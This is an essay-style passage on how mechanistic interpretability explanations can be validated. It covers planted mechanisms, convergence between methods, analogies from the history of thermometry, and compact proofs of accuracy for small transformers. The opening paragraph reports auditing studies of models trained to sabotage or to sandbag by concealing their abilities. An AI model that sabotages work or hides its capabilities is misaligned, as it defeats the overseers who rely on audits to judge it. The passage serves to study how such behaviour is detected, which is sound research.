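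Behavioural tests have limits too. In a blind exercise reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent correctly separated three sabotaging models from two harmless ones by studying their behaviour. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, yet the agent's own report exposed only one of them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors could not reliably identify models that concealed their abilities. Probes on the models' activations helped but also raised false alarms.

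### From planted mechanisms to ordinary models

Zach Furman has described a dilemma in testing interpretability methods on networks whose mechanism is supposedly known. Researchers who train a network realistically can't be sure that it learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, the network or the algorithm may be unrealistic. Both problems have come up in practice. When Lindner and colleagues used training to compress their sorting network, it stopped following the program exactly. When Gupta and colleagues forced networks to follow chosen circuits, the networks ended up with unusually small gradients. Furman doesn't consider the dilemma unsolvable and thinks such tests are well worth doing, but argues that researchers can't aim only for a higher score and neglect other checks.

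Gupta and colleagues argue that any good method should pass a test on their small networks, because a method that can't find the right circuit there won't give faithful results in a much larger model. That is reasonable as long as the method fails for a reason that also applies to the larger model. Subnetwork probing may have failed because of the small gradients, and measuring the gradients in an ordinary network would help show whether the same problem arises there. If they are much larger, the poor result is weak evidence against using the method on that network.

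Carrying a good result over to ordinary models is riskier, for the same reasons that it is risky to project a label from tested inputs to untested ones. Sheshadri and colleagues have 56 models but only four training methods, so anyone predicting how a tool will do on a model trained in some new way has a sample of four. On average, the internal tools caused a loss of between two and three points across three of the methods, but a gain of 6.7 points on models trained with the fourth, which learned from documents and imitation. Someone predicting the fourth result from the other three would have expected a loss. Planting more behaviours in the same four ways wouldn't improve such predictions.

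It also helps to know why a tool works. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a narrow set of examples changes a small, easily interpreted part of its activations. A tool that succeeds by detecting these changes may do much worse on a behaviour that emerged gradually from varied training data. Marks and colleagues have a similar worry about their own exercise, because some training documents stated the secret outright.

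### Would agreement be a coincidence?

Most explanations can't be checked against a known mechanism, so researchers look for agreement between methods instead. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking defended this kind of reasoning with an example from biology. An electron microscope shows small dark dots in blood platelets, which might be real or might be artifacts of the microscope. A fluorescence microscope, which uses entirely different physics, shows dots in the same places. Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two unrelated processes kept producing the same false pattern.

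Hacking's example also includes a planted ground truth. To compare the two images, biologists mount the specimen on a tiny grid with labelled squares. People make these grids by drawing them large and shrinking the drawing photographically, so they know what a working microscope should show. Lindner and colleagues similarly compare current interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

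The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, called a result robust if several independent methods lead to it. Every method can fail, but methods that fail for different reasons are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time. Wimsatt warned that people often overestimate how independent their methods are. For example, many mathematical models in biology seemed to agree that natural selection rarely acts on whole groups of organisms, but the models shared simplifying assumptions unfavourable to group selection, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it first appeared.

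A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a shared assumption can weaken the evidence from agreement between methods. Suppose each method accepts 90% of true explanations and 20% of false ones. In one case, the methods make their mistakes independently. In the other, a shared flaw makes them all accept the same 10% of false explanations, and their other mistakes are independent. The table gives the likelihood ratio, the number by which agreement multiplies the odds that an explanation is true.

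| Methods that accept the explanation | Independent mistakes | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 91 | 7.2 |

A third method adds almost nothing if it shares a flaw with the first two. Nearly all the false explanations that passed the first two did so because of that flaw, so they pass the third as well.

Many interpretability methods overlap in this way. Attribution patching estimates the effects of activation patching, so agreement between them mostly confirms that the estimate is good. Sparse autoencoders and linear probes both assume that a network represents properties as directions. Methods with nothing else in common may still use the same prompt templates. The name mover heads are a better case for Hacking's argument, because the evidence from their weights doesn't depend on patching.

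### Traits and methods

Psychologists can detect some kinds of false agreement by measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations. Campbell and Fiske recommended this in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). Different methods should agree about the same trait (convergent validity), and measurements of different traits should not agree too closely, even when they use the same method (discriminant validity). Scores on anxiety and ambition questionnaires, for example, might correlate only because some people tick "yes" to everything.

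Suppose researchers score all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small for two traits, copying names and detecting repeated words. They measure each trait once by patching and once from the weights. The correlations below are invented.

| Measurements compared | Shared element | Convincing result | Suspicious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying by patching, copying from weights | Trait | 0.70 | 0.45 |
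| Repeats by patching, repeats from weights | Trait | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Copying by patching, repeats by patching | Method | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Copying from weights, repeats from weights | Method | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Copying by patching, repeats from weights | Neither | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Repeats by patching, copying from weights | Neither | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In the suspicious column, the two methods' scores for the same trait correlate at 0.45 and 0.42, hardly more than their scores for different traits (0.38 and 0.40). The methods seem to agree about which heads matter, but not about what those heads do. The two patching scores also correlate at 0.70 although they are supposed to measure different things, perhaps because patching gives a high score to any head with a large influence on the output. A researcher who calculated only the first two rows of the column might report that the two methods support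 each other.

The grid works only if researchers have reason to expect the traits in different heads, as they do for these two traits in the indirect object identification circuit. If one head often did both jobs, the traits would correlate even if the methods were good. The grid also can't reveal an error that makes every method misjudge the same trait in the same way. Few interpretability studies fill in a whole grid, but a single control can provide some of the same evidence. For example, Quirke's control for the heads that seemed to carry an instruction to add showed that the test had no discriminant validity.

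### Thermometers before temperature

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists improved thermometers before anyone knew what a true temperature was. Most early thermometers measured how far a liquid had expanded. To convert expansion into temperature, scientists had to know how the liquid expands as it warms, but they needed a working thermometer to find that out. Weber's critics faced the same circularity with gravitational waves.

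The choice of liquid affected the temperature reading. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that both read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water still give different readings in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads about 44.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to choose between types of thermometer without knowing which one was right. If a type of thermometer measures temperature, two thermometers of that type should agree. Chang calls this requirement comparability. Mercury thermometers failed it at high temperatures, where instruments made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities. This was a good reason to prefer air thermometers to mercury ones, though it didn't prove that they were correct.

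Chang argues that science often improves by correcting the standards it started from. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what they felt. Later they used thermometers to correct their sense of hot and cold. For example, lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in ice. Lord Kelvin then defined temperature without reference to any particular substance, and physicists used his definition to correct the air thermometer.

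Interpretability researchers can apply Regnault's test without an answer key, by running a method twice with an irrelevant detail changed and checking whether the results agree. Some methods do poorly. Noël's SAEs differed in only one training choice, but a given feature was rarely most active on the same token in two of them. Circuit searches do better if researchers look only at the connections that most runs share. There are also early signs that newer methods can correct older standards. For example, results from Haklay and colleagues' agent cast doubt on an earlier study's labeling of one head as a previous-token head.

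Comparability alone does not make a method useful. Two runs of a method that labelled every feature "common words" would always agree, as would two thermometers stuck at 20 degrees. A method must also give different answers for networks that work differently, and planted mechanisms are a good way to test this. They could serve as fixed points with known answers, much as melting ice and boiling water did for thermometry. But mercury and alcohol thermometers agreed at both fixed points and still differed by six degrees in the middle, so methods that agree on planted mechanisms may still disagree on other networks.

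## Can a proof replace sampling?

Tests on planted mechanisms cover only a sample of networks, and most tests of an explanation cover only a sample of inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input. If somebody proves that a network answers at least 95% of all possible inputs correctly, no new input can overturn the result. Running the network on every input would prove this, but it takes far too long for most networks and requires no understanding of them. A compact proof uses an explanation of the network to reach a guarantee with much less calculation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging explanations by the proofs they make possible.

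### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

The researcher writes a program called a verifier, V, which takes the network's weights θ and an explanation π and returns a number. The researcher then proves, usually on paper, that

V(θ, π) ≤ the network's true accuracy, for every θ and every π.

A false explanation can therefore make the number uselessly low, but never too high. The full proof for a particular network is this general argument plus a record of running the verifier on that network's weights. One common design has four steps:

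1. Build an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes.
2. Calculate how far the right answer's logit leads the others in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most that the real network could reduce this lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must answer these correctly.

Researchers judge a proof by its tightness and its length. Tightness is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy. Length is the amount of calculation needed to check the proof, not the time it took to find it. Someone with no explanation of the network can run it on half the inputs and, if it gets them all right, guarantee 50% accuracy. A good explanation gives a much better guarantee for the same amount of calculation.

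For example, suppose a network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. The explanation is that an attention head pays each number 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. In the idealised network, a number's logit is 20 times its share of the attention. Suppose that the real network could reduce any lead by at most 5. (The figure of 3.4 is close to what Gross and colleagues measured, but the 20 and the 5 are invented.)

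The hardest lists contain the largest number, m, once and m − 1 three times. The attention shares are 3.4/(3.4 + 3) = 0.53 for m and 0.47 for m − 1, which gives a lead of about 1.3. That is less than 5, so the verifier can't guarantee that the network is right on these lists. If m − 1 doesn't appear, the hardest lists contain m − 2 three times. The shares are then 0.79 and 0.21 and the lead is 11.8, so the network must be right. 63⁴ + 1 lists, or 93.9% of them, don't contain m − 1. This guarantees an accuracy of at least 93.9% without running the network on any list.

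The network may get the other lists right too. A verifier could guarantee some of them by handling one copy of m − 1 and three copies as separate cases, but this would make the proof longer.

### The first compact proofs

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers on this task, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The networks were 99.92% accurate on average and all worked roughly as described above. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on each.

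| Proof | Calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement in the algebra | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Running every list takes about four million times as much calculation as checking only the simpler lists. Checking the simpler lists is enough because Gross and colleagues proved that if a network of this kind is right on all the simpler lists related to a given list, it is right on that list too. The shorter proofs use more of the explanation, including the fact that small numbers receive little attention.

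The last two rows show that a guarantee also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Both proofs need about the same calculation, but one gives a better guarantee because it loses less when it combines the worst cases of different parts of the network. The explanation's accuracy also seems to matter, because proofs that replace the head's attention pattern with a simpler one, which depends only on the size of each number, tended to give better guarantees for networks that fitted the simplification more closely.

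### Two explanations of the same networks

Later work applied compact proofs to networks with MLPs, including some that were the subject of a dispute. These networks combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of items, such as shuffles of five cards. The 120 possible shuffles form what mathematicians call a group. Given two shuffles, the network has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

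Mathematicians can represent each shuffle as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks use this fact. In their account, a network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs, multiplies them, and chooses the shuffle c for which

tr[ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)]

is largest. Here c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The expression is largest when c is the right answer. Their evidence included ablations and a correlation between this expression and the network's logits.

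Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks with the same design on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found that neurons sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the card in place 1 to place 5. Two shuffles in a row move a card from place 1 to place 5 only if the first moves it to some middle place and the second moves the card in that place to place 5. A neuron can test this by giving each middle place a number (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4), adding the number for one shuffle and subtracting the number for the other. The result is zero only if the middle places match. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of starting and finishing place apply identifies the combined shuffle.

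Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut accuracy from almost 100% to 0%, while reversing both left it unchanged, as expected if the contributions have to cancel. The networks normally turn negative sums into zero, so a single neuron misses about half the mismatches. Making the networks use the absolute value instead cut their average loss, a measure of error, from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted their account equally well, and they couldn't reproduce the rest.

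In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then used compact proofs to study the dispute. They found that both earlier teams had correctly described individual neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. (This is a different group from the Wu and colleagues who defended distributed alignment search.)

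In their own account, a typical circuit uses five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and the matrix for each shuffle rearranges these points. Each neuron handles one pair of points, so the circuit needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. Its output for a candidate answer depends only on how that candidate differs from the right answer. The idealised network therefore behaves the same way on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, so one run is enough to check them all.

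Wu, Jaburi and colleagues built verifiers with the four steps above and ran them on 100 networks. The verifier based on their account took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks, and its average guarantee was 50.4%. A verifier based on cosets could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any network.

The guarantees averaged 50.4%, but they were near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. When the researchers examined the failures, they found that many of these networks didn't fit their explanation. In some, for example, certain pairs of points had no neuron. Among the 55 networks where they found no such deviation, the average guarantee was 91.7%. This figure is somewhat inflated because they looked for deviations after the proofs had failed. But one kind of deviation also went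 with higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that those networks had learned something different.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account couldn't hold, and the results went in the same direction as before. So although the interventions could have refuted the coset account, the original results were weak evidence for it.

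This largely settled how about half of the networks work, and showed that the two earlier accounts were each partly right. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proved that a neuron's response to one input has the form their account describes if and only if it has both properties the earlier teams noticed. Their account also explains an older puzzle, why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix more often than another of the same size. The more common kind needs only 25 neurons for a complete circuit, while the other needs 100. This supports the account independently of the accuracy guarantees.

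The dispute remains open for the other networks. The guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, because the problem may lie in how the informal explanation was turned into a program. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have built unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions into their coset verifier. A poor guarantee is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, even though a tight guarantee from a short proof is strong evidence for one.

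### Testing each step against the network

A guarantee of accuracy concerns only the network's final answers. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) also test the intermediate steps. They divide the network into steps and write the explanation as a program with the same number of steps. They also need rules that translate activations into the program's symbols and back. A valid explanation must satisfy four axioms, each with probability at least 1 − ε on a random input.

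| Axiom | What must agree |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The network's state after several steps, and the program's state after the same steps |
| Component equivalence | The results of a single step, when the program starts from the network's own state |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's final output, with and without the program replacing its first several steps |
| Component replaceability | The network's final output, with and without the program replacing a single step |

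Testing single steps isn't enough because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on half of all inputs.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a transformer that solves a logic puzzle called 2-SAT. Each puzzle has ten conditions such as "A is true or B is false", and the network must decide whether any assignment of true and false to five variables meets them all. According to their explanation, the first layer reads the conditions, and 34 neurons in the second layer test various assignments. The network answers "yes" if any of these neurons is strongly active.

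They compared two descriptions of the neurons. The simple one lists the assignments that activate each neuron. The detailed one also allows for assignments that make a neuron less active. The figures are upper limits on the error, at 95% confidence.

| Description | Disagrees with the neurons' activity | Changes the network's answer when it replaces the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30.9% | 0.3% |
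| Detailed | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The simple description is clearly worse at predicting what the neurons do but better at preserving the network's answers, so anyone who looked only at the answers would have preferred it. The low error rates in the last column also depend on how the description is translated back into activations. Palumbo and colleagues had to set active neurons far above the threshold for counting as active. Otherwise, the error rates rose to 13.5% and 24.9%.

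The other case was the network Nanda and colleagues had analysed, which does modular addition by turning numbers into angles. Palumbo and colleagues found no disagreement on their test data when they treated two intermediate states as equal if both states had the same effect on later steps. When they instead compared the states after rounding to one decimal place, the upper limit on the error rate for one step was 100%. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first is looser because it ignores any difference that doesn't affect the answer.

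All these error rates are statistical. For example, the program's account of the first layer of the 2-SAT network agreed with the network on every test puzzle. This gives an upper limit of 0.004% on the error rate for puzzles drawn in the same way, but it doesn't rule out an exception. Palumbo and colleagues also used Z3, a program that solves logic problems, to check whether their descriptions of the neurons would give the right answer for every possible puzzle. That check can prove that the descriptions solve the puzzles, but only the statistical tests show how closely the descriptions match the network.

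### What a valid proof leaves open

Compact proofs avoid some of the circularity that affects other tests. Gross and colleagues could try 102 proof strategies on the same network and keep the best guarantee without correcting for the number of attempts, because every guarantee was valid. A guarantee also holds whether the explanation came from patching, a lucky guess or a language model. Gross suggested in an interview (Filan, 2025, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*) that this makes proofs a good target for automated interpretability, since a system can't get a high score with an explanation that merely sounds right.

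A proof also removes the problem of induction for the inputs it covers. The proof here covers every list of four numbers from 0 to 63, so no conflicting prediction about the network's accuracy on those lists can be true. But someone still has to choose which inputs to cover, and the proof guarantees nothing about any others.

A valid guarantee does not establish the explanation either. Running every input gives the tightest guarantee and needs no explanation. A tight guarantee is evidence for an explanation when the proof takes little computation, because that would be surprising if the idealised network were nothing like the real one. This evidence supports only the parts of the explanation that the proof uses. Gross told Filan that the first large reduction in computation on the list task requires only one insight, that the network finds the answer by attending to a single number. A proof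 based on that insight would still work if the explanation were wrong about how the network chooses the number.

Two explanations could also lead to equally short proofs with equally tight guarantees, so compact proofs don't ensure identifiability. But some false labels do weaken the guarantee. In Wu, Jaburi and colleagues' verifier, the explanation assigns a role to every neuron, and a wrong role would usually weaken the guarantee by making the idealised network less like the real one. A circuit's faithfulness score doesn't depend on such labels.

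A few thousand random inputs are usually enough if the aim is only to estimate average accuracy. Proofs are more useful when rare failures matter, or when the aim is to find out how much an explanation explains.

### Why large networks are hard

Gross told Filan that running the network on every list of four numbers takes about a minute, but lists of 20 numbers would need roughly as much computation as training GPT-4. Compact proofs avoid this growth only if the verifier can ignore most of what happens inside the network, and proving that something is safe to ignore is difficult.

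Suppose 10,000 small effects each change a logit by 0.01, in random directions. They mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. A proof based only on their sizes has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives a total of 100. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their tiny networks. When they simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

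Non-linear steps make this worse, because the verifier has to consider many ways they could combine. Gross, who was advising a project on crosscoders (sparse autoencoders trained on several layers at once), expected any guarantee to be worthless unless there were nearly as many features as data points. The project aimed instead to measure which features interact in ways the explanation leaves out. Possible remedies include training networks to suppress the noise, and proving what one can about the structured parts and sampling the rest, though sampling would bring back some statistical uncertainty.

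More recent proofs are also limited in scope. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks whether a small circuit makes the same decisions as a simple program on every input in a stated range, and whether each connection is necessary under a stated kind of ablation. It doesn't try to verify whole language models. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits with guarantees that hold over continuous ranges of inputs or patches, but it relies on general programs for verifying networks, which still work poorly on the most advanced models.

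### Can language models write the proofs?

The labour of writing proofs was a major obstacle to verifying ordinary software, and language models have greatly reduced it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), co-written by Gross and Agrawal, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the proofs' total length as 180 million lines. For comparison, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that a landmark computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, from 2005, was about 60,000 lines long.

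Programmers usually know why their code should work, so a proof can follow their reasoning. Nobody knows this about a trained network, and Gross argued in the interview that finding a proof of reasonable size requires understanding the network. Writing the proof is a smaller obstacle, because most of a compact proof is a record of a computer running the verifier, which nobody has to write by hand.

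Language models could still help a great deal. Some of the work is tedious calculation of how far a real network can differ from an idealised one, and Gross found that the same techniques worked for the list task, modular addition and the networks that combine permutations. Language models might also find better explanations. But if even the shortest proof about a network is extremely long, a machine could perhaps produce and check it, and the proof would be valuable as a guarantee but would give little support to any compact explanation of the network.

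People would also have to decide what to prove. EconoTimes's *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proofs rule out crashes for particular ways of running the libraries, on inputs under 64 MB and in a modelled computing environment. When the company Succinct had Claude write proofs about cryptography, most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, according to its *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, because no proof can show that a formal statement means what its author intended. "Outputs the largest of four numbers" is easy to state formally, but nobody has a comparable definition of "never deceives the user".
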